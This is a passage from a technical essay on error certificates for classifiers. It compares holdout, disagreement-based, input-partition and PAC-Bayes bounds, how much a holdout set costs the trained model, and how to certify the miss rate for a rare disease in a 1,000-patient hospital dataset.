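On a credit dataset of 1,000 records, the same size as the hospital's, the error was 30.9% either way, but the certificate rose from 42.3% to 55.7%. Kääriäinen and Langford recommend a large test set when confidence matters most, and the version with unlabelled data when accuracy matters more than a tight certificate.

Two decades later, Bazinet and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, calling the simple model a surrogate. They trained a target network on about 43,000 labelled images from MNIST and another on 36,000 from CIFAR-10, and set aside about 10,000 unlabelled images from each dataset to measure disagreement. The targets had test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. Their certificates at δ = 0.01 depended heavily on how the surrogate got its own:

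| Certificate for the surrogate | Target on MNIST | Target on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout bound, after training on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Sample compression, with another way of choosing the subset | 21.5% | 81.7% |

Pick-to-Learn did much better than the other methods that deliberately choose a subset, because of its special bound. With a continuous loss, to which that bound doesn't apply, it did worst of all. Its result on CIFAR-10 is probably so weak because harder images force it to keep many more examples.

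The best surrogate on both datasets used an ordinary labelled holdout set. The target still trained on all the labelled images, and only the surrogate left some out. Even with this surrogate, the certificate is far from the target's test error on CIFAR-10. If the 9,000 unlabelled images had been labelled, and the target had misclassified them at its test error rate, testing it directly on them would have given a certificate between 6 and 7%.

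Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. For these models, they trained the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled reviews. Those reviews were then no longer independent of the surrogate, so the bound had to count the surrogate's description length twice, once for its error and once for its disagreement with the target. On a loss that runs from 0 to 0.18, DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059, and GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a certificate of 0.152.

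The method can also compare two models when neither can be certified on its own. For the same language models, some versions stored at 4 bits per coefficient had an error provably within about 2 points of the original's. A hospital could use this when a vendor updates a classifier, because records of recent patients, without diagnoses, would be enough to bound how much worse the new version can be.

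In a test on MNIST, the disagreement bound varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images and barely improved beyond that, so Bazinet and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 to 2,000. Many hospitals have that many records without a confirmed diagnosis, but these patients must come from the same population as the labelled ones. If doctors order the confirming test mainly for people they already suspect of having the disease, the patients without a diagnosis are a different population, and the certificate doesn't hold.

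### Dividing up the input space

A compression bound applies to a compressed version of a network, which may be much worse than the network people use. Than and Phan (2025) raise this objection in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* and offer a bound for the original network that needs only its training data. A bound is "vacuous" if it is no better than a trivial limit such as 100% error.

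Their method divides the space of possible inputs into areas and counts the training examples in each. The slack depends only on these counts, the number of areas and the failure probability. Than and Phan computed it for 32 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, at a failure probability of 0.05. With 200 areas the slack was 36.7 points for every network, and a search for better settings reduced it to 33.0. ResNet18, with a training error of 21.2%, got a certificate of 54.3%, and ConvNeXt Large, with a training error of 3.8%, got 36.9%.

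ImageNet also has 50,000 validation images, for which the Hoeffding slack is 0.5 percentage points. ConvNeXt Large misclassifies 15.6% of them, so its holdout certificate is an error rate of at most 16.1%, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

Bazinet and colleagues computed the same bound for their own targets and got 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has 90% error. Both groups report their numbers correctly, but ImageNet has about 30 times as many training images. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the slack is above 100 points however one divides them. Bazinet and colleagues add that Than and Phan drew the areas by clustering the training images, although the theorem appears to require a division that doesn't depend on those images. With randomly placed areas, the bound was vacuous on both smaller datasets.

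Even with a better choice of areas, the theorem wouldn't provide a valid certificate for a network trained on the images used to compute it. Suppose every ImageNet image has a random label from the 1,000 classes, and a program memorises its training examples. Its observed error is 0 and its true error is 99.9%, but the theorem would put the true error at no more than about 37%, because the slack doesn't depend on the model. The proof treats the images in each area as fresh draws even after the model is known, which is true only if the model was chosen before anyone saw the data. For such a model, Hoeffding's inequality on the same 1.28 million images gives a slack of 0.1 points.

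### Combining training and holdout results

A hospital that holds out 200 patients can still use the other 800 to help bound the true error. *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) shows how to combine the evidence from both groups. The simple way is to compute one certificate from each group, with δ/2 for each, and take the lower. This is valid, but the result is never better than the better of the two bounds used alone.

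Langford's method combines a holdout result with a training-set bound, such as the Occam bound. For each possible true error, it multiplies the probability of a holdout result at least as good as the one observed by an upper limit on the corresponding probability for the training result, which comes from the training-set bound. It rules out that true error if the product is below a threshold, which is about 0.0087 for δ = 0.05. For example, if both values are 0.09, neither result alone would rule out the true error, but together they do because their product is 0.0081.

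If the training-set bound is useless, the holdout probability alone must be below 0.0087 instead of 0.05. With 20 mistakes on 200 holdout examples, this raises the certified upper bound on the error rate from 14.2% to 16.2%.

Langford tried the method on decision trees with 13 public datasets of 15 to 12,960 examples, holding out 20% of each and setting δ = 0.1. On a dataset of 90 patients recovering from surgery, the holdout bound on the error rate was 67.1%, and a training-set bound for a tree trained on all 90 was 49.8%. Combining this type of training-set bound with the holdout result gave 44.6%, but that bound covers a tree trained on only 80% of the patients.

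The combination beat the holdout bound on four of the five datasets with fewer than 100 examples and tied on the fifth. It was 1 to 3 points worse on the five datasets with 200 to 1,728 examples, a range that includes the hospital's 1,000 records.

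## How much a holdout set costs the trained model

Moving a patient from the training set to the holdout set usually makes the certificate a little tighter and the model a little worse. For a typical model and 1,000 patients, holding out 200 adds about four mistakes per thousand future patients. This loss is small, and the case for resampling and holdout-free certificates depends on it being large. The loss is larger for models that are still improving quickly with more data, and a few models do better with less data.

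### Learning curves

A learning curve gives a training method's true error as a function of the number of training examples. The error also depends on which examples the method happens to get, so the curve is an average over many training sets of each size. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review the formulas that researchers have fitted to these curves. The one that most often fits well is a power law with an offset,

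R(n) = r + a / n^b,

where r is the error that remains with unlimited data, a is the scale of the error that more data can remove, and b is how fast it disappears. Holding out 20% of the data multiplies the removable part by 1/0.8^b, whatever the size of the dataset. With b = 1/2, that is an increase of 12%. Viering and Loog cite studies of deep neural networks that found exponents from 0.07 to 0.7, which would put the increase between 2% and 17%.

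Learning curves don't always follow a power law. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 and a power law on only 13. An exponential curve flattens much sooner, so the last few hundred examples improve the model less. Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves.

### Splitting 1,000 patients

Overall error is not very informative about the hospital's rare disease, so consider a clinic with 1,000 patients, about half of them sick. Suppose a model trained on n of them has a true error of 0.05 + 1/√n. Training on all 1,000 gives an error of 8.2%. Training on 800 gives 8.5%, and the Hoeffding upper bound on that error, computed from the other 200, is 17.2% on average.

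At this split, moving one more patient to the holdout set lowers the slack by 0.022 points and raises the model's true error by only 0.002. The clinic can therefore keep lowering its expected certificate by moving patients until the two effects are equal.

To find that point, let m be the number of patients held out and N the total. With s = √(ln(1/δ)/2), which is 1.224 at δ = 0.05, the expected certificate is

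r + a/√(N − m) + s/√m.

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m/(N − m) = (s/a)^(2/3).

For a = 1 the ratio is 1.144, so the clinic gets its lowest expected certificate, 14.9%, by holding out 53% of its patients. The model then trains on only 466 patients and has a true error of 9.6%, which is worse than with the 80/20 split. If a buyer demanded a certified error below 15%, the clinic could expect the worse model to pass and the better one to fail. Foong and colleagues arrived at a similar share, about 60%, in their small-data experiments.

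The best share depends only on a, which sets how steep the curve is. The offset r and the total N drop out. Here are the results for 1,000 patients and curves of the form 0.05 + a/√n:

| a | True error, all 1,000 used for training | True error, 20% held out | Certificate, 20% held out | Share held out for the lowest certificate | True error at that share | Lowest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
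| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 84% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.9% | 6.1% | 14.7% | 72% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 17.2% | 53% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 15.6% | 24.3% | 35% | 16.8% | 23.3% |

Holding out 200 patients raises the true error by 0.04 percentage points with the flattest learning curve, which is too little to notice. With the steepest, it raises the error by 1.1 points, or 11 more mistakes per thousand patients.

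Hoeffding's bound also overstates the benefit of a large holdout set. With the binomial tail bound and a = 1, the certificate is lowest, at about 11.8%, when about 40% of the data is held out. An 80/20 split gives about 12.5%, so doubling the holdout set lowers the certificate by only 0.7 points and raises the true error by 0.5 points. A clinic that wants accurate diagnoses has little reason to hold out more than 20%.

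The clinic can't tell from a single split how much the holdout set increases the model's error. If the model's true error is 8.5%, its observed error on 200 patients has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, about five times the 0.4-point increase caused by the holdout set. To measure that increase, the clinic would have to train on several sample sizes and average over many random splits.

### What counts as the best split

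The 80/20 split is mostly a convention. *Sample Observed Effects* (2021) traces it to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes, and to a scaling law that Isabelle Guyon published in 1997. Under that law, the best split depends more on the number of distinct factors in the data than on the number of observations. Researchers have calculated very different best splits because they optimise different things.

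Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, studied classifiers that use thousands of gene measurements from a few dozen to a few hundred patients. They assumed that the researcher would retrain on all the patients after the test, so the final model would lose no training data to the split. They minimised the error in estimating that model's accuracy. This error has three sources: the training subset may happen to give an unusually good or bad classifier, the test set is small, and a classifier trained on fewer patients is worse than the final one. In small samples, the last source is the largest.

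Across their simulations, the best share for training was usually between 40% and 80%. They also estimated it for five real datasets by resampling:

| Task | Patients | Accuracy when trained on all | Best share for training | Extra error from using two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma subtypes | 240 | 96% | 63% | 0.1 points |
| Kidney cancer or normal tissue | 152 | 98% | 53% | 0.4 points |
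| Two types of leukaemia | 72 | 95% | 56% | 0.2 points |
| Two types of brain tumour | 131 | 83% | 31% | 2.2 points |
| Tumour grade | 117 | 78% | 26% | 0.4 points |

The brain tumour classifier stopped improving after about 40 training patients, so the remaining patients were more useful for testing. Dobbin and Simon recommend training on two-thirds of the data when there are at least 100 patients and a classifier trained on all of them would be more than 85% accurate. In their simulations, smaller datasets needed a larger share for training. My formula above gives the same share at every dataset size only because it assumes b = 1/2. If the error falls faster than 1/√n, the best training share shrinks as the dataset grows.

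With 50 patients, their method typically puts 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set, but they consider 50 too few to split at all. Even a perfect score on ten patients gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 69% to 100%. On real data, they needed at least 1,000 random splits to get a smooth enough curve. The rarest class in any of their datasets made up about a third of the patients, so their recommendation doesn't cover the hospital's data, where the rare class is 2%.

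McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, balance accuracy against certainty by choosing the holdout size that minimizes the sum of a model's expected loss and the variance of the loss estimate. For squared-error predictions with symmetric noise, the variance is 4σ²L/m, where L is the loss and σ² is the noise that no model can remove. Researchers can't determine σ² from the data alone, so they have to assume a value, and the best holdout size depends on that value.

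For a linear regression on 1,000 examples whose loss falls as 1/n, their rule would hold out about 59 examples if σ² = 1 and about 20 if σ² = 0.1. The clinic needed to hold out 534 to get its lowest Hoeffding certificate. The difference comes mainly from how the two methods weigh uncertainty, and neither weighting is correct in general. A certificate counts a point of slack as heavily as a point of error, while their rule penalizes a variance that is already small with a few dozen test examples.

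Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of prediction intervals. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that the best split here also depends on the learning algorithm, and that the common half-and-half split is not generally the best.

Researchers can also use a learning curve to bound the performance of the model trained on all the data. Goedhart, Klausch and van de Wiel (2022), in *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves*, split the data at random many times at each of several training sizes and fit a smooth curve to the average scores. They use the curve to pick a training size, compute a confidence bound from every split at that size, and take the median bound. They prove that this bound holds for the model trained on all the data if more data help on average and the bounds from different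 splits depend on one another in a particular way. Researchers can then deploy the best available model and still have a bound for it, but the bound may not hold if either assumption is false.

### Flexible models need more patients

How much a holdout set hurts the trained model depends heavily on the type of model. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, a simulation study from 2014, compared logistic regression with decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. It used artificial populations built from three groups of real patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injuries. The researchers trained models on samples of increasing size and scored each on separate patients.

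Logistic regression reached a stable c statistic at about 20 to 50 events per variable. The more flexible methods needed over ten times as many to reach a stable score and to bring the gap between training and validation scores below 0.01. Random forests usually did not close that gap, even with more than 200 events per variable.

That gap is a poor measure of how much a holdout set harms the trained model, though. A random forest almost memorises its training data, so its training score stays too high however well it does on new patients. According to the study, random forests did about as well as logistic regression on the validation patients. How quickly the validation scores levelled off is better evidence, and logistic regression was again the fastest.

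The hospital has only 2 events per variable. Reaching 20 per variable would take 200 sick patients, or 10,000 records at its disease rate. Its learning curve is therefore probably steep for any method it trains from scratch, so its 1,000 records are less useful for training than the clinic's. Losing the four sick patients in a stratified holdout set hurts the model more than losing the 196 healthy ones.

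The best type of model can also change with the amount of data. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets. On 15 of them, logistic regression did better with small samples and trees did better with large ones. A researcher with 1,000 patients who holds out 500 for testing could therefore choose a different method than if they had compared the methods on all 1,000.

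### Pretrained models

The 2014 study compared methods that train from scratch. Many current models are pretrained on other data and need few labelled examples from the hospital. The clearest evidence comes from medical images. *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC* describes a model that detects head and neck cancer in tissue slides and builds on a network pretrained on other medical images. With 10 annotated patients, its average c statistic was above 0.90, and more patients brought no major improvement. A version built on a network pretrained on everyday photographs didn't reach 0.90 even with 50 patients. With a model like the first one, a hospital with 100 annotated patients could hold out half of them and lose almost no performance.

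Other imaging studies also found that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia et al., 2025) found that two networks pretrained on chest X-rays needed far fewer labelled images than a standard network. Power laws fitted to only 50 labelled cases could also predict where performance would level off. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) tested brain-scan models with 16 to 256 positive cases. For detecting Alzheimer's disease, its pretrained model scored about 15% higher than its rivals at these sample sizes, but all the models performed about equally well with the full dataset.

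Hospital records are usually tables, and the evidence for tables is more mixed. TabPFN, the best-known pretrained model for tables, was trained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes a new dataset as a prompt and predicts without further fitting. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* recommends it for up to 10,000 examples and 500 measurements. *Predicting student academic performance using TabPFN and SHAP* found that it explained between 91% and 92% of the variation in students' results whether it had 500 examples or 3,500. On that task, holding out 20% of the examples would not measurably worsen its predictions.

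Pretraining doesn't always make the learning curve flatten so early. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) measured how well models predict the share of a loan that a lender loses after a default. With 130 observations, a newer version, TabPFN-3, had reached 78% of its best score, compared with 59% for CatBoost, a popular decision-tree method, and 38% for linear regression. So TabPFN-3 had less to lose from a holdout set than the others, but still a lot.

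*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) comes closest to the hospital's situation. Ebrahim simulated datasets of 200 to 3,000 patients in which 3%, 10% or 30% had the outcome, so that he knew every patient's true risk. He measured the average gap between predicted and true risk for three pretrained models and for a form of logistic regression designed for rare outcomes.

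In the main scenarios, the pretrained models were clearly better only with 200 patients and a 3% outcome rate (about six events), where TabPFN-3.5 cut the average gap by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, it was equivalent to logistic regression. Both still benefited greatly from more data. At the 3% rate, even 3,000 patients gave predicted risks close to the truth, by Ebrahim's criteria, in only 35% to 50% of samples. A pretrained model that ranks patients well after a few hundred records may therefore need thousands more before a doctor can rely on its predicted risks.

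Pretraining helps little on larger clinical datasets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. The best established method beat TabPFN on ten tasks, mostly by less than 0.02 on the c statistic. The comparison somewhat favours the established methods, because the researchers picked the best of the twelve by its score on each task. It is also weak evidence about small data, since many of the datasets were far larger than a hospital would have.

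For images, pretraining can make the performance lost to a holdout set trivial and so remove much of the reason to prefer a holdout-free certificate. For tabular data with a rare outcome, pretraining reduces that loss only on the very smallest datasets.

### When more data make a model worse

All of these calculations assume that learning curves never rise. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which they do, even when averaged over all possible training sets. For example, suppose a statistician estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and starts out treating every probability as equally likely. The first estimate is 1/2, which is exactly right. After one flip, it moves to 1/3 or 2/3, and it gets close to 1/2 again only after many more flips.

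With some classifiers, the error falls, rises to a maximum and falls again as training examples are added, a pattern called peaking. The standard example is a linear classifier with no penalty on large coefficients, whose error peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements per example. A hospital with 1,000 gene measurements for each of its 1,000 patients would be at the peak if it trained this classifier on all of them, and holding out 200 patients could improve the model. A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients removes the peak.

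In dipping, the error falls as the training set grows, then rises and never returns to its minimum. This requires a type of model that can't represent the true pattern and a training objective that differs from the measure of success. Both conditions are common. The second holds for most classifiers, which researchers train on a smooth loss but judge by their error rate.

Loog and Viering wrote that nobody knew how often these things happened on real data. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, have since measured it, training a range of standard methods on 72 public datasets at many sizes. About 11% of the curves got significantly worse at some point, and about 14% were either non-monotone or had a shape that broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Up to 5% could be false alarms. The methods differed widely:

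| Method | Share of badly behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

False alarms could explain the first two figures, and the figure for logistic regression is barely above the range they could explain. Standardising the measurements to the same mean and spread fixed most of the neural networks' problems but did little for most other methods. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might remove some of the remaining problems.

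A method can behave well on one measure and badly on another. Decision trees have the best record in that table, which counts mistakes, but in the 2014 study their c statistic fell with more data on the head-injury patients, only 7.6% of whom had the outcome. The drop largely went away when the researchers raised the outcome rate to 50%. TabICLv2, one of Ebrahim's pretrained models, had a related fault. Its average gap from the true risks kept shrinking, but at the two lower outcome rates the share of samples with well-calibrated risks fell after 1,000 patients. Its developers had built in a fixed setting that makes its predictions more extreme. With more data, the predictions probably settled around slightly wrong values, so fewer samples were well calibrated by luck.

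A hospital that uses logistic regression or a random forest can reasonably assume that training on 1,000 patients gives a better model, on average, than training on 800. It needs the same assumption when it refits the model on all 1,000 after a test. If it uses linear discriminant analysis or an untuned neural network, it should check this assumption.

Some methods guarantee that adding data never makes a model worse, but the simplest needs its own holdout set. Loog and Viering describe a wrapper that trains on growing amounts of data and replaces the old model only if the new one does significantly better on validation patients. On small data it will rarely switch models. If the old and new models disagree about 10 of 200 validation patients, the new one has to be right about at least nine of those 10 to pass a test at the 0.05 level.

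## Why rare classes lose most

A model's average accuracy can barely fall while the model gets much worse at finding a rare disease. Sicilia and colleagues argue for using the whole dataset when a disease is rare. They claim that a model trained on every sick patient gets better at recognising the disease, and that the hospital gets a better guarantee about the cases its model will miss. They tested neither claim, since they reported accuracy over all skin lesions together. The first claim is probably right, but the second mostly fails at the hospital's sample size.

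### What an overall certificate hides

The classifier that calls everybody healthy misses every case, yet its error certificate on the hospital's stratified holdout set is 4.5%. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes trained models that end up always predicting the common class when the other class is extremely rare, while their accuracy looks excellent.

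An overall certificate guarantees little about the rare class. If 2% of patients are sick, the true error is 0.98 times the error on healthy patients plus 0.02 times the error on sick ones, so the rare-class error can be up to 50 times the true error. An overall certificate therefore limits missed cases only if it is below 2%. With 200 test patients, the lowest possible certificate is 1.49%, which requires no mistakes at all and still guarantees only that at most 74% of the sick are missed. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses the same kind of multiplier in a proof that converts a bound on ordinary error into one that weights the classes differently. The multiplier is the largest new weight divided by the rarest class's share of the training data, which is 25 for two equally weighted classes with a 2% rare class.

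### Bounding the rare-class error directly

It is better to ignore the healthy patients and apply the bound to the sick ones alone. The number of sick patients in a random holdout set is itself a matter of luck, so fix it at some value m₁. Given that number, the sick patients in the set are independent draws from all the sick patients the hospital might see, and the model misses each with probability equal to its rare-class error. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with m₁ in place of m:

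rare-class error ≤ observed share missed + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m₁)).

For each value of m₁, the certificate fails at most 5% of the time, so it also fails at most 5% of the time when m₁ varies. (If m₁ is zero, the certificate is 100%.) Stratifying the split does no harm, because the guarantee already holds for any fixed number of sick patients.

With four sick patients the slack is 61 points. The binomial tail bound is again sharper, and if the model catches all four it gives a certificate of 53%. The certificates for other numbers, at δ = 0.05, are:

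| Sick patients tested | Holdout set needed at 2% prevalence | Certificate, none missed | Certificate, one missed | Hoeffding slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 52.7% | 75.1% | 61.2 points |
| 10 | 500 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 38.7 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 27.4 points |
| 59 | 2,950 | 4.95% | 7.8% | 15.9 points |
| 600 | 30,000 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.0 points |

Even if the hospital put all 20 of its sick patients in the holdout set, leaving none for training, it could not certify a miss rate below 13.9%. Certifying a miss rate below 5% takes at least 59 sick patients with the exact bound and 600 with Hoeffding's.

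Even these figures are optimistic. A random sample of 2,950 patients contains 59 sick ones on average, so a hospital that wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 59 needs about 3,600. A good model may also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 2%, it detects all 59 only 30% of the time, and a single miss raises the requirement to 93 sick patients.

Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, studied the same dependence in simulations of the c statistic. The statistic's reliability depended on the number of events rather than their share of the data, and it was reliable at low event rates once that number was moderately large. A hospital can therefore judge whether its c statistic is reliable mainly by how many sick patients are in its data, rather than by the size of the dataset.

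An unstratified split can leave even fewer rare cases in the holdout set. About one in five random 80/20 splits would leave two or fewer sick patients in the hospital's holdout set. If the hospital held out only 10% of its patients, about one in eight splits would put none there.

If the hospital wants certificates for several classes at once, it has to divide δ among them, as it would among several models. With δ/2 for the sick and δ/2 for the healthy, the certificate for four sick patients with no misses rises from 52.7% to 60.2%. The shares don't have to be equal, and it makes sense to give most of δ to the classes with the least data. If the sick get 0.045 and the healthy 0.005, the certificate for the sick falls to 53.9%, while the one for the 196 healthy patients, also with no mistakes, rises only from 1.9% to 2.7%.

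### Setting the threshold with Neyman–Pearson classification

Most classifiers produce a risk score, and the hospital chooses the score above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Neyman–Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious error, here missed cases, at α and minimizes the rate of false alarms within that limit.

The obvious method, picking the threshold at which the observed miss rate is just under the cap, often leaves the true rate above the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with a cap of 5% and 1,000 data points, half of them in each class. The true rate was above the cap in about half of the simulations. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

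Their own algorithm trains the scoring model without some of the sick patients and uses those patients to set the threshold. Suppose the hospital leaves out n sick patients, scores them, and puts the threshold at the lowest of their scores. Let t be the score that a share α of all sick patients fall below. The miss rate can exceed α only if the threshold is above t, which requires all n patients to have scored above t. The chance of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the promise holds with probability 1 − δ if

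n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 this gives 59, as before, because the calculation is the same. Here, though, the hospital fits the threshold to the cases and still gets a valid guarantee. With a cap of 10% and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 29, and with a cap of 5% and δ = 0.1 it gives 45. (Tong and colleagues swap these last two numbers.) With enough cases beyond the minimum, the hospital can use the second-lowest score or a higher one, which reduces false alarms.

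The algorithm leaves out half of the rare class, so a hospital with 20 sick patients would have 10 for setting the threshold, and the lowest cap it could enforce is 25.9%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still use the algorithm in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, with default values of 0.1 for both α and δ. Even those looser settings require 22 left-out cases, two more than the hospital has in total.

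Tong and colleagues also applied it to a forecast of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. The 30 left-out onsets were too few to support a 5% cap, even at δ = 0.1. The researchers suggest a 20% cap for political scientists who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the observations without an onset.

The 59 cases are needed only to set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee places no requirement on the size of the training set, which affects only the rate of false alarms. A badly trained model can still meet the guarantee by flagging a great many healthy people. Under this method, the hospital loses the guarantee if it holds out too few cases, whereas training on fewer cases leads to more false alarms.

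An estimate needs far fewer cases than a certificate. If ten left-out patients and one new patient are all drawn from the same source, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score. If the threshold is the lowest score among the ten, the new patient therefore has a 1/11 chance (9.1%) of falling below it, averaged over all the sets of ten the hospital might have drawn. The certificate is higher, at 25.9%, because it allows for unlucky sets of ten.

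In *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data*, Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2024) use the same symmetry argument to correct existing classifiers. They calculate a margin of uncertainty around each class, which is wider for smaller classes, and move the decision boundary away from the rare class accordingly. The correction works best when the classifier already separates the classes well. When it doesn't, they advise retraining with heavier weights on the rare class. The method is a sensible way to set a threshold, but it doesn't certify the result.

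### Whether more sick patients make a better model

Theory supports the first half of the rare-disease argument. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, bound how far a model falls short of the ideal when it is trained on unbalanced data but has to do equally well on both classes. One part of the bound depends on the total number of patients, and another depends on N₁, the number of real rare cases.

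The clinic with 1,000 patients and a true error of 0.05 + 1/√n raised its error by 0.4 points by holding out a fifth of them. If the hospital's rare-class error follows the same curve, with n as the number of sick patients, training on 16 sick patients instead of 20 would raise the miss rate by 2.6 points, about seven times as much. Since only 2% of new patients are sick, that is about one more missed case in every 2,000 patients. The real curve could be steeper or flatter, and the hospital can't determine which from four test cases.

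Copying the rare cases or creating artificial ones does not replace the missing patients. SMOTE, a popular method, creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. In Xia and Klusowski's analysis, this adds an error term of order N₁^(−1/d), where N₁ is the number of rare cases and d is the number of measurements. With ten measurements, N₁^(−1/d) is 0.74 for 20 cases and still 0.50 for 1,000. Repeating the real cases avoids this term, and Xia and Klusowski expect it to do better in general. Neither method helps with testing, because neither adds new patients. A hospital that oversamples before it splits the data may also put copies of one patient in both the training and test sets.

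How the model trains can matter more than four extra patients. Xia and Klusowski give a formula for the best possible classifier when one measurement follows a bell curve in each class. If the centers of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the classifier has a high c statistic of 0.92. Yet at 2% prevalence, the classifier with the lowest overall error misses 83% of the sick, because flagging less extreme patients would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. A threshold midway between the two curves misses only 16% of the sick but also flags 16% of the healthy. More data would not close this gap, because each classifier is already the best possible for its own goal.

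Fitted models also favor the common class. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) proves that, in a two-class linear classifier, any imbalance shifts the intercept toward the common class, and that the shift shrinks as the classes get further apart.

Recent work finds that neural networks learn the rare class late. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the networks' accuracy on rare training examples fell to 0% in the first passes through the data, then recovered. The number of rare examples also mattered, although a few datasets showed little effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) trained a network on four classes of handwritten digits, two of them rare. Accuracy on the rare digits improved only after 100 training steps, and giving mistakes on them more weight made the network improve on rare and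 common digits together.

Many developers stop training when the error on a tuning set stops falling. With two or four sick patients in that set, they could easily stop while the network still classifies nearly everyone as healthy. A method that needs no tuning set would avoid this, as would weighting the classes, which can be done without removing any patients from the training data.

None of these works measures how the miss rate changes as rare cases move from the training set into a holdout set, so the size of the gain is still a guess.

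### A PAC-Bayes bound for ten sick patients

The second half of the argument needs a holdout-free certificate for the rare class. The PAC-Bayes bound can provide one in the same way as Hoeffding's, by counting only the sick patients in the bound set. If the hospital trains its prior on half of the data, 10 of its 20 sick patients are in the bound set, and the slack on the rare-class error is

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√10/δ)) / 20).

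This is smaller than the 61 points from a four-case holdout set only if the KL term is below about 2.6. The sharper versions of the two bounds give the same limit on the KL term when the model misses no cases.

There is one KL term for the whole model, and it grows as the model learns from any of the 500 patients in the bound set. In the overall bound the hospital divides it by 500, and in the rare-class bound by 10. The next table gives the PAC-Bayes-kl certificates for a posterior that makes no mistakes on the bound set:

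| KL term | Certificate for the overall error | Certificate for the rare-class error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 62.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 77.3% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 91.7% |

A KL term of 10 barely changes the overall certificate but makes the rare-class certificate useless. Even in the first row, where the posterior equals the prior, the hospital would get a better certificate, 25.9%, by treating the prior as a finished model and testing it on the 10 cases.

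The largest KL term at which the PAC-Bayes bound beats a holdout set depends on how many patients the hospital would otherwise hold out. If it would hold out only 10% of its patients, including two sick ones, the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter for KL terms up to about 10. But a holdout set with two sick patients can only guarantee a miss rate of at most 78%, and a slightly better guarantee would not help a doctor.

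Class-wise PAC-Bayes bounds go back at least to *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012), which bounds the table of how often members of each class receive each wrong label. It requires at least one example of every class. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical version that covers a single model drawn from the posterior, so the hospital would not have to draw a new one for every patient. It bounds a weighted average of the class error rates, using the worst weights within a set range. If a class can count for at most ten times its share of the data, a 2% class gets at most 20% of the weight. Putting all the weight on the sick requires a factor of 50. With that factor, the slack for the hospital's bound set is 81 points even when the posterior equals the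 prior, compared with 53 for a bound on the sick patients alone that also reserves half of δ for the healthy.

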